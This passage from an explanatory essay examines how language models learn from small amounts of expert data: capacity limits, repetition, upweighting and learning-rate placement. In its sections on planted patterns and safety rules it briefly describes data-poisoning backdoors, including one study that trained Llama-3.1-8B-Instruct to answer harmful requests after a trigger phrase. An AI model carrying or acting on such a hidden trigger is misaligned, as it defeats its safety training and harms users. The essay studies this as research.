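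Storing a random fact such as a 15-bit birth date takes 15 bits and saves 15 bits each time the date comes up, so $s$ and $c$ are equal and the fact's value is its frequency. When a set covers 320,000 people, its share of the data is split among them, so the frequency of each is very low.

A single pattern can be worth storing at a far lower frequency than a birth date. A model that has learned to switch to German after a certain phrase can better predict the hundreds of tokens that follow, so $s$ is large. It already knows German, so it has to store little more than the phrase and the switch, and $c$ is small. All the planted examples teach the same pattern, so they don't compete for capacity. Learning the pattern then depends on whether the model has seen enough examples to find it.

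*Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) gives a theory of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data, where only the real data includes rare knowledge. If $\pi$ is the share of real data, the model starts to learn the knowledge beyond rank $k$ when the total number of examples reaches $k^{\beta}/\pi$, where $\beta$ is a constant. That total contains $k^{\beta}$ real examples whatever the share, so the number of real examples decides when learning starts. The formula doesn't include model size, so this result applies when capacity isn't the constraint.

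Whether other examples contradict the expert data also matters. The planted phrase appears almost nowhere else in the data, so the planted examples may be 0.00016% of the whole dataset, but they are almost 100% of the data that shows what to do after that phrase. By contrast, wrong labels for timing bugs far outnumbered the engineers' labels. A developer should therefore consider the expert data's share of the examples that bear on the same question. But contradiction can't explain why the small model failed to learn the biographies, since nothing in the web text contradicted them.

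### What tests of this interpretation show

The closest test comes from Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. They trained very small models, with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, on artificial facts about how things are related. Some facts were arbitrary. Others followed from rules for combining relations, just as a father's mother is a grandmother. Their theory divides the information that a model keeps about its training data into three parts. If the model recognises every arbitrary fact, and true claims are rare among the possible ones, then

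$$C_{\text{rule}} + C_{\text{gen}} + n_1 \ln\frac{1}{\beta} \le C$$

Here $C$ is the total information the model can keep, $C_{\text{rule}}$ is the minimum needed for the rules, and $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the minimum used up by traces of which examples were in the training set. There are $n_1$ arbitrary facts, and $\beta$ is the rate at which the model accepts false claims as true. To bring $\beta$ down to 1%, the model needs 4.6 nats (about 6.6 bits) per fact, or about 164,000 bits for the 24,704 facts in the main experiments. Picking out one rule from a million equally likely rules takes about 20 bits, however many cases the rule covers.

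Xu and colleagues increased the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then to 6,400, while keeping the number of training examples the same. With 6,400 rules, models generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size trained with fewer rules, though larger models accepted fewer. This supports the idea that facts and rules compete for capacity, and that many rules take up more of it than a few. The experiment doesn't test whether the number of examples needed for one rule stays constant as the weak data grows.

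*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies one rule mixed with random facts, in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A network with enough spare capacity can both learn the rule and memorize the facts. In experiments on images, deeper networks greatly reduced the conflict between the two tasks.

Some evidence counts against a simple division between facts and rules. Gu and colleagues also taught their models to find the slope of a line through two points and the largest of 30 numbers. There are about $10^{60}$ possible lists of 30 numbers, so a model can't succeed by memorising them. Yet small models failed at both procedures when the share of mathematical data was too low, and improved sharply above a threshold. The interpretation could still hold if a procedure takes much more capacity than a link between a phrase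 and a change of language, particularly for a model with 70 million parameters. That is plausible, but it would mean that even a single rule can take a lot of capacity to learn.

Harder rules can also need more examples. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) studied diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images. One complex rule needed a training set of about 4,000 examples. With 1,024 or 2,048, the model memorised the examples before it could learn the rule. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, similarly describes simpler and more predictable text as easier to memorise.

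No general formula yet combines these effects. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how models change during training, lists predicting memorisation as an open problem. It suggests that memorisation depends on the model's remaining capacity, how well it already handles language, and what other data competes for that capacity at that point in training.

### Which case a safety rule resembles

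A developer would want a model to learn to refuse dangerous requests the way it learns the planted pattern, because a few hundred good demonstrations would then be enough, however much other data the model was trained on.

A small number of demonstrations might plausibly be enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, even when they are a tiny share of the data. Pretraining already gives a model some information about what harm is and what a refusal looks like, so the demonstrations may only have to connect the two. The small programs that brought out mathematical ability in Olmo 3 show that very little information can sometimes change what a model does. In one fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only after a certain phrase. The number of planted examples needed barely changed as the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000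 examples. The experiment tested an exception to a safety rule, but it shows that behaviour related to refusal can depend on the number of examples more than their share.

But a safety rule, unlike the planted pattern, has no single cue. A harmful request may mention a weapon, or it may be disguised, like the one about the neighbour's dog that LIMA answered. Recognising such requests also requires many separate facts about poisons, fraud, security flaws and people's motives. If the model hasn't learned these facts already, it has to learn them one by one from the demonstrations, and they will compete for capacity as the biographies did.

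The other difference is that ordinary data contradicts the rule. Web pages include people giving dangerous advice, and fine-tuning sets include thousands of examples in which the assistant follows instructions. Each helpful answer to an ordinary request is correct, but together these answers may teach the model to comply unless the danger is obvious. Adding more such data can weaken the rule in borderline cases, even if the number of refusal examples stays the same. Much less fine-tuning data may be enough to weaken the rule if that data directly contradicts it.

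A safety rule is therefore probably a mixture of the two cases. Refusing openly harmful requests is a simple behaviour with a fairly clear cue, so the number of examples may largely decide whether the model learns it. Judging disguised or unfamiliar requests is more like learning a large collection of facts, so the expert examples' share of the data, their variety and the model's size should matter more. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. A developer could test this interpretation by keeping a fixed set of safety demonstrations, increasing the ordinary data tenfold and then a hundredfold, and measuring refusals of openly harmful and disguised requests separately. If it is right, refusals of disguised requests should decline first.

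## How far repetition and extra weight can go

A developer who can't get more expert data can upsample or upweight the data they have, but both methods have limits. With upsampling, the developer has to find a share of the training data large enough for the model to learn the expert material but small enough that it doesn't memorise the examples.

### The rule of four repetitions

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that repeating data when training large language models helps, with diminishing returns, although earlier work had advised against it. Up to about four passes over a dataset were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Later passes brought meaningful gains until about the 16th, and the gains ended at about 40. Many developers then treated four passes as a practical ceiling.

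The ceiling on repetition doesn't carry over to mixtures. The 2023 experiments repeated the whole dataset, so the model saw nothing new after the first pass, whereas a model trained on a mixture keeps seeing fresh general text between repeats of the expert data. The ceiling also depends on comparing repeated tokens with new ones of the same kind. A developer who has run out of expert tokens has no new ones to use, and only needs to know whether another pass over the old ones helps more than the general text it would replace.

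### Fifteen to twenty passes in a mixture

Sedova and colleagues measured how many passes over a small dataset are worth making when it is part of a mixture, using models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In their main experiments, German web text stood in for expert data. They cut it to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with English web text that never repeated. For each model and each amount of German text, they tried 19 to 27 values for the German share of the mixture and measured the loss on held-out German text.

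When the small dataset's share of the training mix was too high, the loss fell at first and then rose sharply. The rise began after about the same number of passes over that dataset, whether a large share was used in a short run or a small share in a long one. The best number of passes grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. French, Swahili and mathematical web pages showed the same pattern. When the supply of German was effectively unlimited, a higher share always lowered the German loss, so the harm at high shares came from repetition.

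With a set of 50 million German tokens, German's share of the training data at the best number of passes fell from 9.5% in the 101-million-parameter model to 1.9% in the 539-million-parameter one. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger model's run was over five times longer. In full-length runs, both shares come to about 20 passes, which means the two models needed similar amounts of German. The researchers tried no more than about 20 passes for the larger model with this set, so its true optimum could be higher.

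At the same share, larger models began to overfit sooner because they memorise more easily, but they still reached a lower German loss before that happened. Even well-chosen repetition didn't make up for a lack of unique text. On German versions of seven standard tests, the 539-million-parameter model averaged 38.8% with 50 million unique tokens and 42.6% with 1 billion. The 101-million-parameter model averaged 38.6% with 1 billion, so 20 times as much unique German text helped about as much as a model five times the size.

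These runs kept the learning rate constant, which let the researchers compare different numbers of passes within one run. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training, which reduces the effect of the last passes, so the best number of passes may be different in production.

### What another pass is worth

Sedova and colleagues summarise their results in a formula that gives each repeated token less value than a new one. If the model makes $r$ passes over $D_{\text{target}}$ unique expert tokens, those passes are worth

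$$D_T = D_{\text{target}}\,(1 + \rho(r)), \qquad \rho(r) = r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)$$

unique tokens. The constant $r_1$, which the researchers fit to the training runs, controls how quickly repetition loses its value. The table shows what the formula gives for 50 million expert tokens if $r_1$ is 10, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Passes | Expert tokens seen | Worth in unique tokens | Value of the last pass, relative to the first |
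|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 50 million | 100% |
| 4 | 200 million | 180 million | 78% |
| 12 | 600 million | 384 million | 35% |
| 20 | 1 billion | 475 million | 16% |
| 40 | 2 billion | 540 million | 2% |

Under these assumptions, 50 million tokens can never be worth more than 550 million, however often the model sees them.

The next step adds the general text. In a run of $D_{\text{total}}$ tokens with an expert share of $h$, the effective amount of data is

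$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h)\,D_{\text{total}} + \tau D_T$$

where $\tau$ is how much a new expert token is worth compared with a general one, for the purpose of predicting expert text. For models of a fixed size, the loss on the expert text is then

$$L_{\text{fix}} = E + \frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no amount of data removes, $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly data reduces the rest, and $\gamma h$ is a penalty for a high expert share.

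The formula also shows why the best number of passes can be well above four. Each extra expert token replaces a general one. After $r$ passes, another repeated expert token adds $\tau e^{-(r-1)/r_1}$ to the effective data, while the general token it replaces would have added 1. Ignoring the penalty, the developer should therefore keep repeating until the two are equal, which happens at

$$r = 1 + r_1 \ln \tau$$

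If $r_1$ is 10 and an expert token is worth five general ones, it is worth making about 17 passes over the expert data. If an expert token is worth only one general token, a single pass is enough. The number of worthwhile passes therefore depends on how much the model learns about the expert subject from the general text, as well as on how quickly repetition loses its value.

At a fixed share, $D_{\text{eff}}$ can only grow as the run gets longer, so the formula's predicted loss can only fall, whereas the measured loss sometimes rose. The formula can help a developer compare shares, but it can't show when a run has started to overfit.

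### How well the formula predicts

Sedova and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of each training run and tested it on the second half. They scored its predictions with a weighted $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The formula scored 0.95 for German, 0.88 for mathematics and 0.80 for a mix of Wikipedia and scientific papers. A formula that counts repeated tokens as new scored 0.78, 0.78 and 0.72. The 2023 approach, which doesn't distinguish between the two sources, scored −40.7 for German, strong evidence that it doesn't work for mixtures.

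A developer cares more about whether the formula recommends a good share. If a run with the recommended share takes 10 billion tokens to reach a loss that a run with the best share reaches in 7.4 billion, 26% of its training was wasted. That was the median waste for this formula, compared with 88% for the formula that ignores repetition.

The predictions were less reliable for a model larger than any used to fit the formula. For that model, the median waste was 24% for mathematics and 58% for German. It was at least 94% for French and Swahili, which the researchers attribute to the narrow range of shares they tested at that size. They also leave open whether the fitted constants hold for models with billions of parameters. A developer could use the formula to choose which shares to test, but would still need to run the tests.

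The number of passes doesn't have to be exact. In experiments with two scarce sources, a wide range of values did as well as the best possible run would with 10% less training. The best number fell sharply as the sets grew, from about 30 with 20 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 million of scientific papers to below 7 with 25 times as much of each.

### More text or more passes over the best text

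A developer who uses a classifier to select expert-like text can get more by lowering the cut-off. Sedova and colleagues tested this with a 101-million-parameter model and a web crawl that a quality classifier had ranked. The top 1% came to 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.80 with the top 1% as the scarce set and 2.33 with pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles. A slightly narrower band, from the 95th to the 99th percentile, was the best choice for the first 5 billion tokens, after which repetition made it less useful.

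The comparison put the top 1% at a disadvantage because the smallest share the researchers tried was 10%, which in a run of 30 billion tokens means about 115 passes over 26 million tokens. A share of 1% or 2% would have been closer to the 15 to 20 passes that worked for German. But the heavy repetition doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers made every band ten times larger, a 10% share meant only about 11 passes over the top 1%, and the band from the 95th to the 99th percentile still did best.

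Quality mattered when repetition was equal. With every set cut to about 135 million tokens, the top 1% by quality gave the lowest loss, followed by the top 5%, 10% and 20%.

A larger expert set helped in the web experiment because the model had been seeing each page too often. The opposite change helped in the experiments with synthetic biographies, where Gu and colleagues found that a model learned more after they discarded half of the expert set. Each fact in the full set had appeared too rarely for the model to store it. Before changing the size of an expert set, a developer needs to know whether the model sees each example too often or too rarely.

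### Why small trials choose the wrong mixture

Developers often choose a mixture by testing several on short runs. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show why this can fail when part of the data is scarce. In the earlier example, a 30-billion-token run makes 12 passes over 50 million expert tokens at a 2% share. A trial one-sixteenth as long, with the same share, doesn't complete even one pass. The trial therefore doesn't show the harm from repetition, and larger expert shares look better in it than they would in the full run.

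The remedy is to shrink the expert set by the same factor as the run. If the trial is $1/S$ as long and uses $1/S$ of the expert tokens, the number of passes is

$$\frac{h \times D_{\text{total}}/S}{D_{\text{target}}/S} = \frac{h \times D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

which is the same as in the full run. In the example, the trial would use about 3 million of the 50 million expert tokens.

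Zhou and colleagues tested this using 117 million tokens of highly rated Wikipedia articles and 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts as stand-ins for expert data. They mixed each dataset with web text and looked for the share of scarce text that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same source. The table shows the best share of Wikipedia text for their largest model, which has 1.17 billion parameters.

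| Length of run | Best share, using the whole Wikipedia set | Best share, with the set shrunk to match |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million tokens | 100% | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 15% |

The best share of Wikipedia in the training data was 15%. The shortest ordinary trial gave an estimate of 100%, and the shortest matched trial gave 5%. The matched estimate was much closer, but it was still only a third of the best share, which matters to a developer who paid for the expert data.

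Ordinary trials also had lower error when the researchers ran two of different lengths and extrapolated the trend. For this model and the Wikipedia set, the error fell to 9 points. For each mixture tested, two such trials use about 19% as many tokens as the full run, compared with 6% for one matched trial. Matching therefore gives a similar result with about a third of the tokens.

Matching failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. The shortest matched trial was off by 55 points for Wikipedia, compared with 25 for the shortest ordinary trial. This model needed about 24 passes in the full run, and a sixteenth of the Wikipedia set probably contained too little text for it to learn from. When two sources were scarce, a single matched trial also led to a mixture with too much web text, but two matched trials were enough to find the best mixture for a 757-million-parameter model.

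Sedova and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 passes, but the two largest models in the full runs did best with only about five. The length of the runs may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues trained every model on the same 3.74 billion tokens, so the larger ones got far fewer tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Best Wikipedia share | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
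| 30 million | 125 | 75% | 24 |
| 124 million | 30 | 35% | 11 |
| 345 million | 11 | 20% | 6 |
| 757 million | 5 | 15% | 5 |
| 1.17 billion | 3 | 15% | 5 |

Sedova and colleagues used about 100 tokens per parameter in their German runs. This is closest to the first row, where the two studies roughly agree. Model size and tokens per parameter change together in this table, so it can't show which of them matters. Developers now train small models on thousands of tokens per parameter, far more than either study used.

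### A cap of seven in practice

*Olmo 3* sets a more cautious limit for pretraining. It first removes duplicates from its web crawl, which cuts the number of documents by 75% and makes it possible to choose which pages to repeat. It then sorts the remaining pages into 24 topics and ranks the pages in each topic by quality. Better pages can appear more often, up to a maximum of seven times, which the paper calls "empirically determined". In one example, the worst 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times.

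The team built 250-billion-token mixtures from 1 trillion tokens. They got better results by including several copies of the top 5% and single copies of other good pages than by taking one copy of the best quarter.

The limit on repetition also guards against misleading results from small trials. To choose the proportions of its sources, the team trained many models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each. These runs were too short to show the effect of repeating a source during training on 6 trillion tokens, so the team ruled out any mixture that would repeat a source more than about four to seven times. In the final data, mathematical web pages supplied 152 billion tokens from a pool of 34 billion, so each page was used about 4.5 times on average.

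Under a limit like this, a very small expert set can make up only a tiny share of pretraining. Seven passes over 50 million tokens would be 0.006% of the Olmo 3 pretraining run, and 20 passes would be 0.017%. The team thinks that valuable but small sources may have little effect in pretraining and are better saved for midtraining.

### Extra weight instead of extra copies

Upweighting expert examples has the same limits as repeating them, since the two methods differ only because updates use small batches. Suppose each batch has 100 examples and 1% of the data is expert. About 37% of batches then contain no expert example. Giving expert examples ten times the weight leaves those batches unchanged and makes the others push the model ten times as hard towards the expert data. With ten copies of each expert example instead, nearly every batch contains several.

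Li and colleagues compared upsampling with upweighting in translation models, using a rare language pair to stand in for expert data. They had 600,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs and 56 million English–Czech pairs. The size of the updates varied much less with upsampling (a variance of 0.62, compared with 2.25 for upweighting). The upsampled models also learned Romanian faster but were more likely to overfit it. With enough training, both methods reached the same loss on held-out text.

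To get the speed without the overfitting, Li and colleagues upsampled the rare languages heavily for the first half of training and then returned to natural frequencies. In a test with eight languages, this raised translation scores for the rarest languages by 3.1 points and lowered scores for the most common by 0.2, compared with using natural frequencies throughout.

### Why the effect of weights fades

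Weights can also lose their effect when a model trains on the same data for a long time. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and counted how many new pictures the network called dogs. The weights made a large difference early in training, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on individual pictures about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

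The researchers saw the same thing when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, while developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why this happens. Their argument applies once a network classifies every training example correctly. Each example then has a positive *margin*, which measures how far it is on the right side of the boundary between the classes. The network can reduce its loss further by making its parameters larger, which makes it more confident about every example without moving the boundary. In a simplified form, if $s$ is the scale of the network's outputs and $m_i$ is the margin of example $i$ after dividing out that scale,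 the example contributes

$$w_i\, e^{-s m_i} = e^{-s\left(m_i - \frac{\ln w_i}{s}\right)}$$

to the loss. The right-hand side shows that a weight of $w_i$ has the same effect as making the margin smaller by $\ln w_i / s$. As training continues, $s$ grows without limit and this adjustment shrinks to nothing.

Suppose an expert example has a weight of 100 and a margin of 0.5, and a weak example has a weight of 1 and a margin of 0.4. When $s$ is 10, the expert example contributes about 37 times as much to the loss. When $s$ is 46, they contribute about equally. When $s$ is 100, the weak example contributes about 220 times as much, because it is closer to the boundary. As $s$ keeps growing, the examples with the smallest margins determine the boundary, whatever their weights.

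The boundary approaches its final position slowly. For linear models, Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining distance, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ updates. The limit after a million updates is therefore half the limit after a thousand. This helps to explain why the weights affected BERT for so long.

Anything that stops the parameters from growing can preserve the effect of extra weight. Early stopping and a strong penalty on large parameters (*L2 regularisation*) both do this. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the parameters' size, and Byrd and Lipton found that it didn't help. They found that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect, but they couldn't establish why. The L2 penalty is awkward to use because the effect of a given weight also depends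 on the strength of the penalty, and there is no obvious way to choose the two together.

When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and extra weight on the remaining examples didn't reverse the shift. For the company whose older model marked every timing bug as safe, extra weight on the engineers' labels can balance the wrong ones if the new model learns general patterns. But if it trains until it has memorised every snippet, the weights will probably stop mattering. New timing bugs will mostly resemble snippets with the wrong label, so deleting the wrong labels would still help.

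### One pass or many

The argument about margins shouldn't apply to most pretraining data. The model sees most general text only once or a few times, which is too few to fit all of it. It also couldn't predict every next token with certainty, because the same words can have many reasonable continuations. For linear models, Xu and colleagues show that example weights have a lasting effect on the part of the data that the model can't fit perfectly. Upweighting expert text in a single-pass run should therefore keep working, although their proof doesn't cover language models.

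Giving expert text more weight is unlikely to help much once it has been repeated as many times as is useful. A passage the model has memorised produces a very small gradient, so it hardly changes the parameters, and multiplying that gradient by ten still leaves it small.

The fading could matter most in fine-tuning, because developers often make several passes over a small set. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested up to 256 passes. In place of expert demonstrations, they used worked solutions and other long answers written by stronger models. They kept the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how many different examples the model saw. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, averaged over two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

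| Passes | Different examples | Training tokens predicted correctly | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% |

The model did best after it had memorised its training examples, with no general text mixed in. This differs sharply from the pretraining results, but the two kinds of study measured different things. As Kopiczko and colleagues added passes, the loss on held-out examples kept rising, which indicates overfitting, but the model's answers improved. Much of the gain came from learning to finish answers, since models trained for one pass completed 24% of them and those trained for 32 passes completed about 89%. Repetition may therefore be less harmful when the examples demonstrate a way of behaving than when the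 model has to learn the statistics of a language or a subject.

Repetition has limits here too. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128. In a separate experiment with 16 passes over mathematics solutions, increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 raised the Olmo model's average from 26.1% to 35.5%. The table compares runs with the same amount of training, so it doesn't show that a developer should discard examples.

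There seems to be no direct test of whether the effect of weights fades in recent language models. Kopiczko and colleagues gave every example the same weight, but their results suggest when fading could happen. Between 16 and 32 passes, the Olmo model began predicting every training token correctly, which is the equivalent of classifying every picture correctly. After three or four passes, it still got about a sixth of the tokens wrong, so extra weight on expert demonstrations should still have an effect at that point. The effect may remain even after 32 passes, because Byrd and Lipton found that it faded long after their networks had fitted the training data. Developers also usually lower the learning rate to near zero by then, which would stop the fading early.

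A developer can also use the expert examples to weight the other data during training, rather than fixing the weights in advance. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, with a separate target set that could consist of expert examples. Its calculation accounts for how the optimiser rescales gradients, so the best weights depend on the optimiser as well as the data. The model wouldn't have to train on the expert examples, so it would have less opportunity to memorise them.

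## Whether expert data works better early or late

The learning rate weights training examples even if the developer sets no weights, because it scales the size of each update. An example moves the model about ten times as far at a rate of 0.001 as at 0.0001. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the learning rate an "implicit importance weight". Expert data saved for the end of a run, when the rate is lowest, gets less of this weight than any other data.

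### Recency and the learning rate

Developers accept that drawback because models forget earlier training data. Wei and colleagues inserted passages into different parts of a training run and tested the model's recall of them every 2,000 steps. Recall rose until the insertions ended, then declined. Models that saw the passages only early in training remembered less of them at the end than models that saw them late.

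The cost is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose the learning rate stays at its peak for the first 90% of steps and then falls linearly to zero. If the peak rate and the length of the run both count as 1, the first part adds 0.9 to the summed learning rate. The last part adds 0.1 × ½ = 0.05, so its share of the total is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.9 + 0.05} \approx 5.3\%$$

Expert data that fills the last tenth of the run gets only about 5% of the summed learning rate. Other schedules give it much less. The table excludes the short warm-up at the start of most runs.

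| Learning rate | Share of the summed rate in the last 10% of steps |
|---|---|
| Constant | 10% |
| Constant, then linear to zero over the last 10% | 5.3% |
| Linear to zero over the whole run | 1% |
| Cosine curve to zero over the whole run | 0.16% |

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end, so the final steps are all very small. A *warmup-stable-decay* (WSD) schedule holds the rate constant and then lowers it.

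The sum counts an early update as much as a late one of the same size, although the model has far longer to overwrite the early one. It also leaves out a benefit of small updates. Large updates keep the parameters moving around, and lowering the learning rate lets them settle, which is why the loss usually drops quickly when the rate does. The sum also leaves out how ready the model is to learn from the data. *Position* cites evidence that models absorb particular passages best about 10% to 20% of the way through training, perhaps because a model earlier in training doesn't yet handle language well enough to store them.

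The effects of recency and a falling learning rate can cancel out. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted documents at different points in the training of an OLMo 2 model. Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) showed that each document left a clear trace at first and that later training overwrote most of it. The traces of late documents had less time to fade, but they were weaker to begin with because the learning rate was low. As a result, early and late documents were equally detectable at the end of training, and a comparison made only then would have missed the forgetting. According to the paper, this cancellation depends on the learning-rate schedule.

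### Sorting web pages from worst to best

Luo and colleagues measured how much less models gain from the best data when the learning rate is low. Their stand-in for expert data was web pages that a quality classifier scored highly. The classifier favours pages that resemble good instruction data and popular explanations on Reddit. The team trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from lowest score to highest.

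With a constant learning rate, sorting the data by quality gave a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality pages than random order. Most of that advantage disappeared under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, and under a cosine schedule the sorted order did worse than the random one. Sorting helped less when the decay lasted longer or ended at a lower learning rate.

One remedy is to lower the learning rate less. The best final rate was about a third of the peak for sorted data, compared with close to zero for random order. Another remedy is to keep the rate constant and average the parameters of the last six checkpoints, which cancels some of the random movement without shrinking the updates. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

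| Learning rate | Random order | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| WSD | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with checkpoint averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The combination of sorted data, a milder decay and checkpoint averaging did best, with an average score 1.64 percentage points higher than random order with the usual decay. That is a modest gain at a single model size, and the smaller differences in the table could be chance. In the cosine row, sorted data scored higher than random order, although its loss was no better.

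Some of the benefit seems to come from showing the model the bad pages early. When training ended with a high-quality stage, sorting only that stage left the average score almost unchanged (47.45, compared with 47.49 for random order and the usual learning-rate decay). Sorting both stages raised it to 48.69. This puts the worst pages at the beginning, and Luo and colleagues suggest it helps because the model has the longest time to forget them.

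*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found the same interaction in a model with 100 million parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Raising the share of curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best score of four runs when the learning rate fell only during that 10%, but slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule. The learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak in both cases, so the last 10% of training accounted for roughly 6% of the learning rate summed over the whole run in the first case and 2% in the second.

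The low learning rate may also explain a result in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. Adding code 105 billion tokens into a 128-billion-token run barely helped the models. The paper suggests a "plasticity window", an early period when a model's internal features are still easy to change. But Liu, Neubig and Xiong used a cosine schedule. If it ended at zero, the learning rate had already fallen to about 8% of its peak when the code was added, so the updates may have been too small for the models to learn the code, even if their features were still easy to change.

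Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this combination to train a released model with 2 billion parameters, described in *PCMIND-2.1-KAIYUAN-2B Technical Report*. In the last three training phases, they ordered the data by quality and used a moderate learning-rate decay and checkpoint averaging. They also found that a single quality score, which is a weak substitute for an expert's judgement, can be a poor way to sort data. On some common-sense tests, models trained on the highest-scoring pages did worse than models trained on lower-scoring pages.

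Sorting data by difficulty is separate from choosing when to use expert data, and it helps early in training. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) trained over 200 models and gained up to 3.5% by starting with easy text and then switching to random order.

### What the finished model retains

A developer with a fixed schedule still has to decide where in the run to put the expert data. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) propose putting the best data where the *training re-evaluation curve* is lowest. To measure this curve, they train a model on a uniform mix of text, then compute the finished model's loss on each training batch in the original order. Because all the batches come from the same mix, a lower loss at some point in the run means that the model retained more of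 what it saw there.

To test this, they trained models with 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a blend that was 30% code, their stand-in for expert data. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. Under all three schedules, the best position was where the curve was lowest.

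One schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The code worked best when it was placed before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss fell steadily after it.

Training a large model twice just to find this point would be absurd, so Bergsma and colleagues predict the curve from the settings of the optimiser. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, by an amount that depends on a *weight decay* setting $\lambda$. After $T$ steps, the contribution of update $i$ to the final parameters is proportional to

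$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

The factor $\eta_i\lambda$ is small when the learning rate is low, which reduces the effect of data that arrives late. The product is small when many later steps have shrunk what the update added, which reduces the effect of data that arrives early.

It still overrates early updates. An early update suited the model as it was then, and it may no longer help once the rest of the model has changed. Bergsma and colleagues correct for this with a second factor. If $t$ is the fraction of training completed, the predicted shape of the curve is

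$$\hat{L}(t) = 1 - c(t)^{1/2}\, t^{m}$$

where a larger $m$ discounts early updates more heavily. They fitted a rule for $m$ on models with 111 million parameters. The predicted curves had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones in models of up to 3.3 billion.

The correction makes a large difference. In one of their 610-million-parameter settings, with 80 tokens per parameter and a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, the coefficients $c_i$ alone would put the best moment about 68% of the way through training, while the corrected formula puts it at about 94%.

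Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain a result from Meta. Training on school mathematics problems at the end of pretraining helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger model saw the problems in the final 40 million tokens, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. Each batch held 16 million tokens, so the model made only about three updates in that stretch, each tiny because the learning rate was so low. The explanation is plausible, though a model that size may also have had little left to learn from school problems.

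The researchers then tried the method on a model with 3.9 billion parameters, already trained on 900 billion tokens. They continued training for another 18 billion tokens and added 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text either halfway through or at the end. Adding it halfway through worked better at all three learning rates, but the losses differed only slightly, ranging from 1.784 to 1.794. At the highest rate, even adding the text halfway through left the model worse at predicting mathematical text than it had been before the extra training.

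The curve can rank positions within one schedule, but it is unreliable for choosing between schedules. It also describes how well the model retains ordinary text. The placement tests used billions of expert tokens without repeating any, so their results might not hold for a few million tokens repeated many times.

### General text in the last stage

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested that smaller case. Their models had 150 million parameters and trained on a total of 4 billion tokens, nearly all general web text. The target data was 4 million tokens of mathematical web pages, code or instructions with answers, again as stand-ins for expert data. They repeated it 64 times in the fine-tuning experiments and 32 times in midtraining, because more passes raised the loss on held-out target text.

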